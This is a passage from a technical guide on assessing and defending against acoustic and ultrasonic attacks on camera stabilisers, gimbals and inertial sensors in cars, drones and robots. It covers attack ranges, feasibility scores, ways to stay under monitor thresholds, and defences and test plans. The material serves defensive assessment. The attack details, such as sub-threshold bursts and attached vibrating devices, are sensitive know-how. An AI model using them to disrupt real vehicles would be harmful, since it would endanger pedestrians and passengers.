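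A simple estimate shows why distance is such an obstacle. Sound from a small source spreads over an ever larger area, so its level falls by 20 decibels each time the distance grows tenfold:

level at distance r = level at r₀ − 20 × log₁₀(r / r₀)

The sound level falls from 110 decibels at 0.1 metres to 90 at 1 metre, 72 at 7.6 metres and 70 at 10 metres. Restoring the lost 40 decibels at 10 metres would take 10,000 times the sound power. For the 2021 measurement, if 10 watts is enough at 1.1 metres, causing the same false rotation at 10 metres would take about 830 watts, because the required power grows with the square of the distance.

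Both figures are rough. Air also absorbs sound just above the range of hearing, by roughly half a decibel or more per metre, which makes the attack harder. But sound from a narrow-beam loudspeaker weakens less with distance than the formula predicts, and 110 decibels was the level in one set-up, not a minimum for all gimbals.

*Giving AI a Headache* proposes low tones for longer range, but they don't avoid the problem. Air absorbs them less, but that saves only a few decibels over 10 metres, and the 40-decibel loss from spreading is the same at every pitch. People nearby would also hear a loud tone.

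### Lasers and the claim of 100 metres

Li and colleagues write that long-range ultrasonic emitters and lasers could "potentially" extend such attacks beyond 100 metres. For the emitters, they cite the 2021 paper, whose measurements went up to 1.2 metres, and an encyclopedia article about long-range acoustic devices, which are loudspeakers that project speech and warning tones. Neither source shows a gyroscope responding at 100 metres.

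The laser claim rests on a short workshop paper, *WIP*, in which Shamsi, Chandrasekar and colleagues (2024) used rapid laser pulses to make sound. Each pulse heats a tiny spot so abruptly that it sends out a pressure wave, and a train of pulses makes a tone. The sound starts at the target instead of at the attacker, so in principle it avoids the spreading loss. The laser can heat the air beside the target or the target's surface, but heating the surface burns it.

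| Step | Measured or modelled | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gyroscope chip on a plastic board, laser in focus on the plastic | Measured | False rotation of about 3 radians per second, 300 times the sensor's noise |
| Same board, 21 cm from the focal point | Measured | About 0.08 radians per second, for over 5 seconds |
| Complete drone, laser burning its body | Measured | Blurred video |
| Complete drone, laser heating the air or out of focus | Measured | No visible change in the video |
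| Stronger laser | Modelled with a loudspeaker at 98 to 110 decibels | Blurred video |
| Effect on object detectors | Modelled by adding blur, based on the worst frame of each video, to existing images | YOLOv8's mAP fell by 41.1% on average |

The paper's goal is interference that doesn't damage the target, but only the method that burns the drone blurred its video. The drone's gyroscope sits in the middle of the body under thick plastic and metal, which probably weakened the sound from outside. In the laboratory, the focal point was only 7 centimetres from the lens, so the experiment doesn't show whether the attack would work at long range.

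The detector results are weaker still. The laser's scores on two unrelated image collections are identical on all four measures, which looks like a copying error, so one of the two drops averaged to get 41.1% is unreliable. Two larger detectors scored almost the same at 98 and 110 decibels, which doesn't fit the paper's suggestion that accuracy falls as the sound gets louder. *SoK*, the survey of vehicle attacks by Zhang, Luo and colleagues, describes the laser work as confined to the laboratory, and Xiao and colleagues note that long-range lasers need fixed installations.

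### At the roadside

A roadside loudspeaker can affect a passing vehicle only while the vehicle is in range. For a vehicle that passes close beside the source,

time in range = 2 × range / speed

With the 7.6-metre range, a car at 50 km/h is exposed for 15.2 metres, or about 1.1 seconds. In the earlier example, the car could lose sight of a pedestrian for 1.9 seconds and still stop with firm braking, so a single pass would leave 0.8 seconds to spare. With gentler braking, the limit was 1.1 seconds, so a single pass would leave nothing to spare. If the pedestrian stepped out 25 metres ahead, the limit would be only about 0.1 seconds even with firm braking, but the attacker would need the pedestrian to appear at exactly the right moment.

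Creating a false object takes less time. In 1.1 seconds, a camera running at 30 frames a second records 33 frames, and a tracker with the settings described earlier adds an object after six. One pass could therefore last long enough to cause needless braking if the blur happens to produce a false object in the car's path.

At 50 km/h, the car's movement also raises the pitch of the sound by about 4% as the car approaches the source and lowers it by about 4% as the car moves away. In the hypothetical sensor with a Q of 100, a tone 4% away from resonance moves the mass about 12 times as far as a steady push would, compared with 100 times at resonance. The 2021 and 2023 road tests don't cover this effect because the loudspeaker travelled with the camera in both.

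Slow machines stay within range of a fixed source for longer. A warehouse robot at 1.5 m/s would spend about 10 seconds within 7.6 metres of a loudspeaker, but in the earlier example it could safely go without detecting a person for only 2.1 seconds. A hovering drone could be exposed indefinitely, but at 10 metres above the ground it would be beyond the longest distance at which researchers have demonstrated an attack.

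### In a following vehicle

A vehicle that keeps pace with its target removes the time limit and the change in pitch, but not the distance. If it follows one second behind at 50 km/h, the gap is 14 metres, and a camera behind the windscreen is perhaps 3 metres further forward. By the spreading formula, 110 decibels at 0.1 metres becomes about 65 decibels at 17 metres, and the target's body is also in the way. From the next lane, about 2 metres from the camera, the level would be 84 decibels, which is 26 decibels short of 110, a factor of 400 in power. The attacker also has to hold that position in traffic until a pedestrian or another hazard appears.

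### On or inside the target

An attached source removes most of these obstacles. It can sit within centimetres of the sensor, send vibration through solid material, and run for as long as its power lasts. The in-flight trials in *Banshee* used such a device, and Li and colleagues suggest that someone posing as a maintenance technician could fit one during routine servicing.

Someone with that much access could more easily cover a lens or loosen a bracket. An attacker would use a hidden vibrating device mainly to control when the failure happens or to make it look like ordinary blur.

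An attacker can take over a loudspeaker already in the vehicle remotely, but must first break into the vehicle's software. The assessor should rate that break-in as a separate step. The loudspeaker must also be able to play the necessary frequency, and many car loudspeakers may not reach the ultrasound to which gyroscopes often respond. The supplier can address both points by stating which computer controls each loudspeaker and the highest frequency it can play.

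### What else the attacker needs

Ji and colleagues assume that the attacker can obtain a camera of the same model and learn its focal length, exposure time and sensor positions. Li and colleagues assume that the attacker has an identical gimbal and live position data. According to Xiao and colleagues, most studies assume the attacker can examine an identical device or read its documents beforehand. Getting an identical device is easy if the target is a phone or a consumer drone, but much harder if it is a robotaxi camera that isn't on sale, unless the same part appears in a repair catalogue or a scrapyard. One unit may be enough, since Trippel and colleagues found that two units of each accelerometer model behaved alike.

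The difficulty also depends on the attacker's aim. *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019) reports that some motion sensors respond to sound on only one axis, and leaves open whether anyone can precisely control all three axes at once or for long periods. Making the detector report a particular false object may require such control. Hiding an object usually takes only a strong blur, so the assessor should rate the two aims separately.

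### Ratings for the three positions

Suppose a delivery vehicle's camera has a gyroscope-based stabiliser and is available as a spare part. The attacker wants to hide pedestrians long enough to use up the vehicle's time margin. The grades below are judgements based on the evidence above, and another assessor could reasonably choose different ones.

| Factor | Roadside | Following vehicle | On or inside the target |
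|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to six months: 17 | Up to six months: 17 | Up to a month: 4 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Expert: 6 | Expert: 6 |
| Knowledge | Restricted: 3 | Restricted: 3 | Restricted: 3 |
| Window of opportunity | Difficult: 10 | Moderate: 4 | Moderate: 4 |
| Equipment | Bespoke: 7 | Bespoke: 7 | Specialised: 4 |
| Total | 43 | 37 | 21 |
| Feasibility | Very low | Very low | Low |

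The roadside and following attackers need bespoke equipment and a long time because nobody has demonstrated an attack on a moving vehicle at the range they require. An attacker who attaches the source to the vehicle can use equipment similar to what researchers have already used.

Some ratings change when a single grade changes. If development took one month instead of six, the roadside total would fall to 30 and its rating would stay very low, but the following vehicle's total would fall to 24, which would raise its rating to low. If the delivery vehicle parks overnight in an open yard, the window for attaching a device becomes easy, and the total for the third position falls from 21 to 18, which raises its rating to medium. Parking arrangements can therefore affect feasibility as much as the camera's design does.

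Assessors often choose the window of opportunity by judgement. *WOLVES* (Kamtam, Lu and colleagues, 2025) proposes estimating it by simulation. For a roadside source, a traffic simulation could replace the single 1.1-second pass with a distribution of times in range, including the much longer times for vehicles in queues or at red lights.

Design teams can also set a rating as a target. A draft companion document, ISO/SAE DPAS 8475, introduces "targeted attack feasibility". GlobalPlatform's *Overview of ISO PAS 8475* (2025) describes this as the rating expected once protections are in place. At the time of that presentation, the concept was informative, not a requirement, and the document was due to be published in early 2026. DIN's *Road vehicles* (2026) still lists the document as a draft in its July 2026 edition.

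### No known attacks outside research

There appears to be no public record of an acoustic attack on the camera of a vehicle, drone or robot outside research. The six projects in Li and colleagues' comparison of earlier acoustic attacks were all research. The 2017 US government alert warned of a weakness in accelerometers, not of an actual attack. The lack of known cases is only moderate evidence that none has occurred, because a few seconds of blur look much like an ordinary detection failure, and an investigator would have little reason to look for ultrasound.

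On present evidence, the threat from roadside attacks on moving cars with multiple sensors is remote. Attackers have simpler ways to disrupt a vehicle, the demonstrated distances are short, and nobody has made a self-driving vehicle crash with sound. Zhang, Luo and colleagues stress that success against one component doesn't guarantee harm to the whole system, and Xiao and colleagues cite doubts in other studies about whether many sensor attacks are practical outside the laboratory. These reasons are less convincing for a stabilised camera on a slow robot or a drone that strangers can approach or handle.

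A feasibility rating can become out of date while the vehicle is still on the road. One aim of the ISO/SAE (2021) standard is to keep up with "evolving attack methods". Published research reduces the time and expertise that the next attacker needs. If somebody released a ready-made tool for the delivery vehicle's camera, an attached attack might take a proficient person a week using public information. With the easy access of the open yard, the total would then be 1 + 3 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 9, which means high feasibility. Li and colleagues slowed this process by withholding the software and hardware details that would allow direct misuse. Lasers could also change the range of an attack, and Shamsi and colleagues cite demonstrations of sound-producing lasers light enough for one person to carry.

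Between the 2021 and 2026 work, the attack advanced from blurring single frames to steering a tracker in real time, but the loudspeaker stayed about 10 centimetres from its target. An assessor should therefore record the assumptions behind each grade and rate the attack again when one no longer holds. This could happen after a demonstration from more than 10 metres against a moving camera, the release of a ready-made tool, or the sale of a previously unavailable camera as a spare part.

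## Choose protections and check that they hold

Some of the cheapest protections are outside the camera. In the delivery-vehicle example, parking in a locked yard instead of an open one lowers the rating of an attached device from medium to low. But a locked yard doesn't reduce engine vibration, so most products also need protection in the sensor, the stabiliser or the software.

Researchers have measured few of these protections on a camera. Most of the figures come from drone flight sensors, where false motion readings cause a crash instead of a blurred image. An assessor therefore has to convert each figure into pixels of smear or metres of position error before relying on it.

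### Keep sound and vibration away from the moving parts

Acoustic isolation surrounds the sensor with material that absorbs or blocks sound. Ji and colleagues suggest a fabric of fine metal fibres or a metamaterial, a structure whose shape blocks chosen frequencies. Li and colleagues suggest acoustic foam. The false reading is proportional to the sound pressure, so an enclosure that reduces the sound by 20 decibels cuts the false reading to a tenth. A false yaw rate of 0.5 radians per second falls to 0.05, and the smear in the example camera's 10-millisecond exposure falls from 10 pixels to 1.

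An attacker can overcome 20 decibels of isolation by using 100 times the power. If 10 watts was enough to disturb a phone at 1.1 metres, the attacker would now need 1,000 watts at that distance. Moving the same 10-watt loudspeaker to 11 centimetres would have the same effect, so isolation protects much better against a roadside source than against one on the vehicle. An attached device can also send vibration through the screws and circuit board, where foam does little.

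In tests by Trippel and colleagues, one phone's body weakened the false reading by about 14 decibels while another's barely weakened it, so a drawing of the housing can't replace an acoustic test of the finished camera.

Isolation also has side effects. Jeong, Kim and colleagues warn that an enclosed sensor may overheat (*Un-Rocking Drones*, 2023). Metal shields add weight and can interfere with the radio link, according to *MARS* (Meng, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a study of drones whose inertial sensors are under attack.

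Damping mounts deal with vibration that travels through the frame. A camera on a soft mount has its own natural frequency f₀, and if the mount has little internal friction, it passes on approximately this share of a vibration at frequency f:

share passed on = 1 / |(f / f₀)² − 1|

A mount with a natural frequency of 20 Hz passes on about 1% of an engine vibration at 200 Hz, but 180% of a vibration at 25 Hz. It therefore protects the camera from the engine but amplifies some of the shaking from a rough road. A softer mount moves this amplification to lower frequencies, but it sags more under the camera's weight. A 5 Hz mount sags 10 millimetres, compared with 0.6 millimetres for a 20 Hz mount. A softer mount may also let the camera rock, and rocking by 0.1 degrees shifts the example image by 3.5 pixels. The assessor should film a test chart with and without the mount at the frequencies the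 machine produces.

The remedy for a loose lens is to hold it still, as the magnet did in the experiment by Long and colleagues. A fixed-focus lens is held still permanently, but it loses close-up focus.

### Stop the false signal inside the chip

An analogue low-pass filter weakens fast vibration before the converter samples the signal. After sampling, aliasing has already made the vibration look like slow movement, which a filter can't separate from real movement. Far above its cut-off frequency, a simple filter divides the vibration's amplitude by the ratio of the vibration frequency to the cut-off frequency. With a cut-off at 50 Hz, a 5,000 Hz vibration falls to a hundredth of its original amplitude, and a second identical filter in series reduces it to a ten-thousandth.

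Each of these filters also delays real motion by 1 / (2π × 50) seconds, or 3.2 milliseconds. If the camera shakes 10 times a second, this delay makes the stabiliser leave about 20% of the shake uncorrected with one filter and about 40% with two. A higher cut-off shortens the delay but lets more of the false signal through.

A filter also can't remove the constant offset from an overloaded amplifier, so the circuit needs an amplifier with enough range as well as a good filter. In *SoK*, their survey of sensor weaknesses, Xiao and colleagues expect filters and converters to overload in the same way, although nobody has yet exploited this. Some of the accelerometer models Trippel and colleagues tested had neither fault, so buying a better part can be enough. The protection then depends on whoever buys the parts, since a cheaper substitute may lack it.

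Software filtering is easier to add but much weaker. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *VIMU*, a defence system for drones, simulated the effect of sound on two gyroscope models. One gave false rotation readings of up to 0.93 radians per second, oscillating at about 20 Hz, and the other gave readings of up to 1.9 radians per second, oscillating at about 206 Hz. A simple filter with a 30 Hz cut-off would leave 83% of the slower signal and 14% of the faster one.

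Jeong and colleagues found that software filters also fail because the time between sensor readings varies slightly, an effect called sampling jitter. In a vibration of 5,040 cycles a second, one cycle lasts 198 microseconds, so a reading taken 50 microseconds late measures the mass a quarter of a cycle further along. Jitter therefore spreads the false signal across many frequencies, including the low ones that the filter must let through. In their tests, jitter that is harmless in normal flight was a key cause of crashes during exposure to sound.

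Another option is for the chip to average two readings taken half a vibration cycle apart. The mass is then on opposite sides of its rest position, so the false signals nearly cancel. If an attacker plays a tone 5% away from the expected frequency, about 8% of the false signal remains, but the mass also responds less to that tone. The method doesn't remove the constant offset from an overloaded amplifier, because both readings contain it.

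Sampling at random moments replaces a steady alias with noise. Jeong and colleagues argue that this makes a drone easier to crash, even though an attacker can no longer choose the false motion. Noise may do less harm to an image than a steady alias would. Suppose a gyroscope takes 1,000 readings a second at random points in the vibration, with a peak false rotation of 0.5 radians per second. By a rough estimate, the errors partly cancel and leave a typical smear of 2 pixels in 10 milliseconds and 4 pixels in 30 milliseconds, compared with 10 and 30 pixels for a steady alias. At 100 readings a second the benefit disappears, because a single reading determines the correction for the whole exposure. Random sampling might therefore suit an optical stabiliser with a fast gyroscope but not a sensor that also controls flight.

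Some gyroscopes have two masses that move in opposite directions. Rotation deflects them in opposite directions, while sound pushes both the same way, so subtracting one position from the other cancels most of the sound's effect. If the strength of the two masses' responses differs by 2%, about 2% of the effect remains. An attacker may do better at a frequency where one mass resonates and the other doesn't, so these gyroscopes still need sound tests across the full frequency range.

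A sensor with a higher resonant frequency is useful mainly against ordinary noise. *Rocking Drones with Intentional Sound Noise on Gyroscopic Sensors* (2015) found that some gyroscopes popular in drones resonate at audible frequencies. Replacing one with a gyroscope that resonates at ultrasonic frequencies keeps music, speech and much motor noise away from the resonance. An attacker with an ultrasonic loudspeaker can still make the replacement resonate.

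These changes to the chip or its circuit suit new designs. Li and colleagues consider them generally infeasible for drones already on sale, whose owners have to rely on the measures below.

### Limit the stabiliser or leave it out

A stabiliser can't smear an image faster than it can move the picture. If the designer limits its correction to a maximum rate ω_max, the worst smear that false rotation can cause is

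smear ≤ f × ω_max × T

With a limit of 0.1 radians per second, a false reading of any strength smears the example camera's image by at most 2 pixels in 10 milliseconds and 6 pixels in 30 milliseconds. Real shaking above the limit remains partly uncorrected. The assessor can choose the limit from recordings of the vehicle's normal vibration. If normal roads often shake the camera at 0.5 radians per second, any limit that leaves the stabiliser useful is too high to protect against the false motion in the phone experiment.

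Limiting how far the lens can move works in a similar way. If the lens can shift the picture by only 5 pixels to each side, the false correction in one frame can't exceed 10 pixels.

For gimbals, Li and colleagues observed that limiting the turning rate lowered the attack's success, but they don't give figures. In the earlier example of two people 1.5 metres apart, the screening rule for trackers gave 1.5 radians per second, so a limit of 1 would leave some margin. The limit also restricts how fast the motors can correct for real tilting, because they turn the camera relative to the drone's body. If a gust tilts the body at 2 radians per second, the motors can cancel only 1, so the camera still turns at 1 radian per second and the picture moves by 67 pixels between frames. This may make a tracker lose its target in wind.

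Leaving out motion-based stabilisation closes the path completely but leaves all the real shaking in the image, so the decision depends on how much blur the shaking causes. A camera that shakes at 0.2 radians per second blurs the image by 0.4 pixels in a 1-millisecond daylight exposure, but by 12 pixels in a 30-millisecond exposure at night. A camera without stabilisation may therefore be good enough for a robot that works in bright light, but its images may be too blurred for a car after dark.

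An image-based stabiliser, which needs no inertial sensor, is a compromise. Ji and colleagues propose adding one after the existing stabiliser as a second barrier. It can move a displaced frame back into place, but it can't remove blur from movement during the exposure, and it works poorly in the dark. Li and colleagues expect it to help little against the much larger movements of a gimbal.

### Detect false motion while the machine runs

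A microphone is the cheapest detector. The software must monitor only the narrow frequency bands in which the product's own sensors resonate, because most loud sounds, such as a lorry's, hardly affect the sensors and would otherwise cause false alarms. The microphone's sampling rate must be more than twice the highest frequency in these bands. A device clamped to the housing can shake the sensor while making little sound in the air, so the test of the detector must include one. Ji and colleagues propose the microphone but didn't measure how well it detects attacks.

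A second inertial sensor is useful only if it reacts differently to the interference. Meng and colleagues point out that two chips of the same model resonate at the same frequency, so one tone can disturb both. The two gyroscope models in the VIMU simulation gave false rotations of different strength and speed, so comparing their readings would reveal the difference. Trusting the majority is risky because, in an attack Wang and colleagues describe, two of three gyroscopes give false readings and the drone's voting rule rejects the one that still works. Any disagreement should therefore raise an alarm. A gyroscope that measures rotation with light has no vibrating mass, but it costs far more than a MEMS chip.

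A magnetometer, or electronic compass, can also check a gyroscope. With a false yaw rate of 0.5 radians per second, the gyroscope shows a turn of 2.9 degrees in a tenth of a second while the compass heading stays the same. The compass cannot detect rotation around the magnetic field's direction, and motors and steel structures disturb its readings. Li and colleagues list Gyro-Mag, a 2025 system, among the methods that look for disagreement between sensors, but object that gimbal cameras often lack the extra sensors these methods need.

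Li and colleagues also list ADC-Bank, a 2024 method that needs specialised hardware. Extra converters can be used to sample the same signal at two rates. A vibration of 2,001 cycles per second appears as 1 cycle per second when sampled 100 times a second, but as 36 when sampled 97 times a second. Real rocking at 1 cycle per second looks the same at both rates. The comparison misses the constant offset from an overloaded amplifier because that is also the same at both rates. Li and colleagues give no detection rates for Gyro-Mag or ADC-Bank, so a buyer should ask the supplier for the detection rate, false-alarm rate and delay, measured on the product's own sensor.

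Comparing the gyroscope with visual odometry needs no extra hardware. How the comparison works depends on the stabiliser:

- **Unstabilised camera.** If the gyroscope reports 0.5 radians per second, the view should shift by 33 pixels between frames. If it doesn't shift, the reading is false.
- **Optical stabiliser.** The software must first add the lens movement back to the shift in the image. Otherwise a well-corrected real movement, which leaves the image still, would look like a false one.
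- **Gimbal.** Because the controller keeps the reading at zero, the sign of an attack is a gyroscope that reports no rotation while the whole view moves.

This check takes at least one frame interval, plus image-processing time. It becomes unreliable in the dark, in front of a blank wall or behind a lorry that fills the view, and it can miss vibration that reverses several times between frames. Li and colleagues call it promising but didn't test it.

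### Monitors that predict the machine's movement

A model-based monitor calculates how the machine should be moving and compares that with the inertial sensor's readings. VIMU predicts a drone's rotation from the commands to its motors. MARS measures the speed of each rotor with an optical or magnetic tachometer, which doesn't react to sound. MARS then calculates thrust and torque from these speeds and combines them with position and compass data to estimate the drone's tilt.

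MARS then adds up the differences between prediction and reading in a running total, a method called CUSUM (cumulative sum):

new total = max(0, old total + difference − b)

The allowance b absorbs normal noise. Each time the total passes a threshold, the monitor records an anomaly. It raises the alarm if the share of anomalies in a recent window of readings is too high.

Meng and colleagues compared MARS with two monitors that rely on the drone's usual position software. The table shows their simulation results. The detection rates are for a plain resonant tone, with each monitor set to a 1% false-alarm rate. The last column covers two kinds of tone that the attacker varies to push the reading in one direction.

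| Monitor | Detection rate, plain tone | Mean delay, plain tone | Mean delay, varied tones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared test | 79.2% | 1.51 s | 0.32 s and 0.06 s |
| CUSUM with the usual software | 93.7% | 0.63 s | 0.18 s and 0.08 s |
| MARS | 99.8% | 0.02 s | 0.04 s and 0.02 s |

The older monitors reacted slowly because they used the attacked sensor to make their predictions, so its error entered the predictions too. The assessor should check any monitor for this fault by listing the sensors its prediction uses. The simulated sound acted on every axis of the gyroscope and accelerometer at full strength, which makes an attack easy to notice. Monitors could take longer to detect a weaker attack or one on a single axis.

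Such monitors protect the drone's flight, but Li and colleagues argue that they don't transfer to gimbals, whose friction and complex controllers are hard to model. Yaw is easier to check on a road vehicle because its wheels measure it independently. If the rear wheels are 1.6 metres apart, a real yaw rate of 0.5 radians per second makes the outer wheel roll 0.8 metres per second faster than the inner one. At 50 km/h, that yaw rate would need a sideways acceleration of 0.7 g, which rarely occurs in normal driving. But wheel speeds don't measure pitch, so a monitor that uses only them would miss a vertical smear.

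### What a false alarm rate means on the road

Suppose a monitor checks every frame from a camera that records 30 frames a second, and raises one false alarm per million frames. The car would have about one false alarm every 9.3 hours of driving. With eight cameras and a separate monitor for each, it would have one about every 70 minutes. A fleet of 10,000 single-camera cars that each drive an hour a day would have about 1,080 false alarms daily.

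At the 1% rate used to compare the drone monitors, the same camera would average one false alarm every 3.3 seconds. In practice the alarms would cluster, because neighbouring readings share the same window, and the machine would spend about 36 seconds of every hour in a false alarm.

Requiring three alarms in a row can reduce false alarms and adds less than a tenth of a second of delay. If each frame independently has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of three in a row is 0.01³, or one in a million. But a pothole can disturb several frames in succession, so the assessor needs long, continuous recordings from normal use to find the real rate. The drone comparison contains at most 13 minutes of flight without an attack, far too little to show a rate of one in a million. The paper also reports a total of 20,000 readings, although multiplying its own figures gives 200,000.

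There are no known attacks outside research, so almost every alarm in service would be false or caused by natural vibration. An alarm caused by natural vibration can still be useful, because a badly shaken camera needs attention whatever the cause. But the first response to an alarm must be mild enough to happen every week without annoying the driver or startling drivers behind.

### Rebuild the true signal

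Some systems try to keep working during an attack by replacing the false readings. In *Software-based Realtime Recovery from Sensor Attacks on Robotic Vehicles*, Choi, Kate and colleagues (2020) run a "software sensor" beside each physical one. It predicts what the physical sensor should read and takes over when the two disagree. Small prediction errors add up once nothing corrects them. Wang and colleagues point out that this method needs a working accelerometer when sound has disabled all gyroscopes, although both usually sit in the same chip.

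Jeong and colleagues recorded how real sensors react to resonant sound, used the recordings to model the disturbance, and trained a neural network called a denoising autoencoder to turn disturbed readings back into clean ones. The network needs no other sensor, so it can work even when sound reaches every inertial sensor on the drone. They report that it worked in experiments, including some with physical sensors.

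An autoencoder of the same kind did badly in the MARS simulation. Meng and colleagues let a drone hover, started an attack and measured how long the drone stayed in the air. They did ten runs for each combination of method and attack type. The table covers the three acoustic attacks.

| Recovery method | Mean time until the crash |
|---|---|
| Software low-pass filter at 30 Hz | 1.3 to 2.8 s |
| Autoencoder | 1.8 to 2.2 s |
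| Tilt calculated from position and heading alone | 1.8 to 2.0 s |
| MARS | No crash |

The researchers slowed the simulation fivefold so that the autoencoder could supply 250 readings a second, so lack of speed doesn't explain its failure. However, they trained their own version of the autoencoder and applied the strongest disturbance on every axis at once. Each team tested its own method under conditions it chose, so an independent comparison would be more convincing than either result. MARS is also limited because its thrust calculation is accurate only near hovering, so the drone has to brake first.

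*SpecGuard* (2024) describes a recovery method that keeps a vehicle within its mission rules, such as a limit on its distance from the planned path. Tests on real vehicles included an obvious attack on a ground rover's gyroscope and a stealthy attack on a drone. The method recovered successfully twice as often as DeLorean, the best earlier method, but added twice as much processor load.

None of these methods has been shown to keep a camera image sharp. A stabiliser needs the corrected reading during the exposure, and Li and colleagues expect a large neural network to be too slow for a gimbal. Rebuilding the signal is therefore more promising for navigation and flight than for stabilisation. For stabilisation, switching off the stabiliser's false correction may be enough.

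### Choose the fallback

Freezing the stabiliser is usually the first step after an alarm. The image then moves by m, the real shaking alone, instead of m − s. If the road shakes the camera at 0.05 radians per second and the false yaw rate is 0.5, freezing cuts the smear in a 10-millisecond exposure from 9 or more pixels to 1. The stabiliser still has to hold the lens in the centre, because an unpowered lens hangs loose and shakes with the sound. A gimbal can lock its motors at a fixed angle to the body. The camera then tilts with the drone, and a tilt of 10 degrees moves the view by about 350 pixels, so the tracker may need to pause.

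The next step is for the planner to rely less on the blurred camera. It should treat any region that only this camera covers as unknown, because the camera may miss objects there. Obstacles detected by lidar or radar may still reach the planner, depending on the fusion rule, but neither sensor can read the color of a traffic light, so lights need a separate rule, such as stopping at the line.

Slowing from 50 to 30 km/h increases the time the car in the earlier example can tolerate losing sight of a pedestrian from 1.9 to 4.8 seconds. But with gentle braking at 2 m/s², slowing down takes 2.8 seconds, so the car still needs fast detection. Within the 1.9 seconds, the monitor has to raise the alarm, the lens has to settle and the tracker has to confirm the pedestrian. If these steps take 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 seconds, the car loses 0.4 seconds. A monitor that took 1.5 seconds, like the slowest one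 in the drone comparison, would bring the total to 1.8 seconds and leave almost no reserve.

The Autopilot crashes suggest that handing control to a driver takes too long for the car to wait. The car should therefore prompt the driver to take over while it continues to slow down and steer using its other sensors. It should stop only as a last resort, and only where stopping is safe.

The MARS drone follows a similar sequence. It brakes, hovers until it is stable and resumes its mission without the inertial sensor, then returns to normal control when the alarm ends. A camera system should wait for several quiet seconds before returning to normal control, because an attacker could otherwise pulse the sound and disrupt the stabiliser each time it restarts. The wait also lets an attacker easily keep a robot slow or idle, which may be acceptable in a warehouse but not for an ambulance.

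### If the attacker knows the monitor

A common objection is that an informed attacker will keep the false motion just below the alarm threshold. Wang and colleagues assume such an attacker, who knows the monitor's settings and injects the largest error that doesn't trigger the alarm.

Such an attacker can sustain a false rotation equal to the CUSUM allowance b indefinitely without triggering the monitor, because it never increases the total. If b is 0.05 radians per second, the example camera's image smears by 1 pixel in 10 milliseconds and 3 pixels in 30 milliseconds. This is too little to hide the pedestrian at 50 metres, who is 20 pixels wide.

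An attacker can also use short bursts. Suppose the monitor takes 250 readings a second and raises an alarm when its running total exceeds 10. A false rotation of 0.5 radians per second adds 0.45 per reading, so the attacker has to stop after 22 readings, or 0.09 seconds, to avoid detection. The total then takes 0.8 seconds to fall back to zero. The attacker can blur about three frames in every 27, and most trackers can keep tracking through a gap that short. In general, the share of time at a false rate ω can't exceed b / ω over a long period, where b is the amount the monitor subtracts from each reading.

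Navigation is less well protected because small errors accumulate. A false yaw rate of 0.05 radians per second turns the estimated heading by 29 degrees in ten seconds unless another sensor corrects it. A monitor threshold that protects the camera can therefore still let a robot get lost. The assessor should use the monitor's settings to calculate the effects on both the camera and navigation, instead of asking whether evasion is possible.

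A smaller allowance gives an attacker less room but causes more false alarms, because noise alone starts to build up the total. VIMU's detector averages the differences over time before comparing them with a threshold, so random noise cancels and a persistent error stands out. According to Wang and colleagues, it detects more stealthy attacks than three earlier systems. They estimate that a skilled attacker could still delay an alarm by several hundred milliseconds, so VIMU holds new readings in a buffer and discards them if an alarm follows. The buffer needs 501 places to hold readings for half a second at 1,000 readings a second.

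A buffer can't protect an optical stabiliser, because the stabiliser must act on each reading during the exposure. An electronic stabiliser could use buffered readings, but if this also delays the images used for perception by half a second, a car at 50 km/h travels 7 metres during the delay.

An attacker can also falsify the reference. Li and colleagues warn that someone might deceive visual odometry and the gyroscope together so that the two agree. *Sensor Deprivation Attacks for Stealthy UAV Manipulation* (2024) describes an attack that changes the settings of a drone's inertial sensor without using sound. One gyroscope kept reporting a constant value while the flight software updated its estimate at the same rate as before, so a monitor that checks only whether estimates arrive on time would miss the attack. Evasion is harder when the reference relies on different physics, as rotor and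 wheel speeds do, and when the fallback doesn't depend on the sensor under attack.

### Match protections to paths

The table gives a starting point for each path in the inventory. The last column describes the evidence that the protection works in the finished product.

| Path | Prevent | Detect | Fall back | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inertial sensor to stabiliser | Tested chip with a strong analogue filter; limit on correction rate and travel; no motion-based stabiliser if real shaking is small | Gyroscope against visual odometry or wheel speeds; microphone for the resonant bands | Hold the lens in the centre, discount the camera, slow down | Smear in pixels at the longest exposure, with sound on |
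| Inertial sensor to gimbal | Isolation of the gyroscope; limit on turning rate | Gyroscope against visual odometry; second gyroscope of another model | Lock the motors, pause tracking, hover or land | Turning rate on each axis; target switches and losses, with sound and in wind |
| Loose lens or autofocus part | Fixed-focus lens, or a lock that holds the lens | Sharpness of a known pattern in view | Discount the camera, slow down | Image shift with the lens free and held |
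| Mount or housing | Stiffer bracket or damping mount; locked lens thread | Visual odometry against a gyroscope on the machine's body | Slow down; repair the mount | Test chart filmed at engine, rotor and road frequencies |
| Inertial sensor to navigation software | Sensors of different models; isolation | Rotor or wheel speeds, compass and lidar against the inertial sensor | Navigate without the inertial sensor; stop only where the machine can hold its position | Position error during the sound and for a full trip afterwards, including false motion just below the threshold |

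## Plan the tests and decide how many are enough

The tests for these paths differ widely in cost. One person can play sound at a gyroscope on a bench, but driving a car towards a dummy pedestrian takes a closed road and a crew. The machine's owner, or an assessor working for them, should therefore run the cheaper tests first and use the results to decide which expensive ones to run.

### Five levels, from the chip to the whole machine

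The tests should take place in an enclosed room or on a closed site, with equipment the owner controls and hearing protection for everyone present. Ultrasound needs the same care as loud noise, because nobody can hear how strong it is.

| Level | What the assessor measures | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor alone | False rotation and acceleration on each axis | Whether the chip responds, and at which pitches | The effect of the housing, lens and stabiliser |
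| Complete camera | Smear and shift of a test chart, in pixels | How far the image degrades on its real bracket | Whether the software still finds objects |
| Camera with perception software | Detector errors and gaps in tracking | How long real objects go missing | How the machine reacts |
| Simulated driving or flight with the measured blur | Late braking, needless braking, collisions | The effect of the errors over thousands of runs | Anything the simulator leaves out |
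| Whole vehicle, drone or robot | Its actual movement on a closed site | Whether sensors, monitors and fallback work together | Rare failures, because the runs are few |

At the first level, the assessor bolts the chip to a heavy plate, so that any motion in its output is false, and raises the pitch of the sound in small steps. For the hypothetical sensor with a Q of 100, steps of 5% could leave the nearest tone 2.5% away from resonance, where the mass moves only a fifth as far as at resonance. If the chip gives no false readings at any pitch, at the strongest sound that could reach it, the assessor can rule out the interference paths through that chip. The lens and the bracket still need to be tested at the second level.

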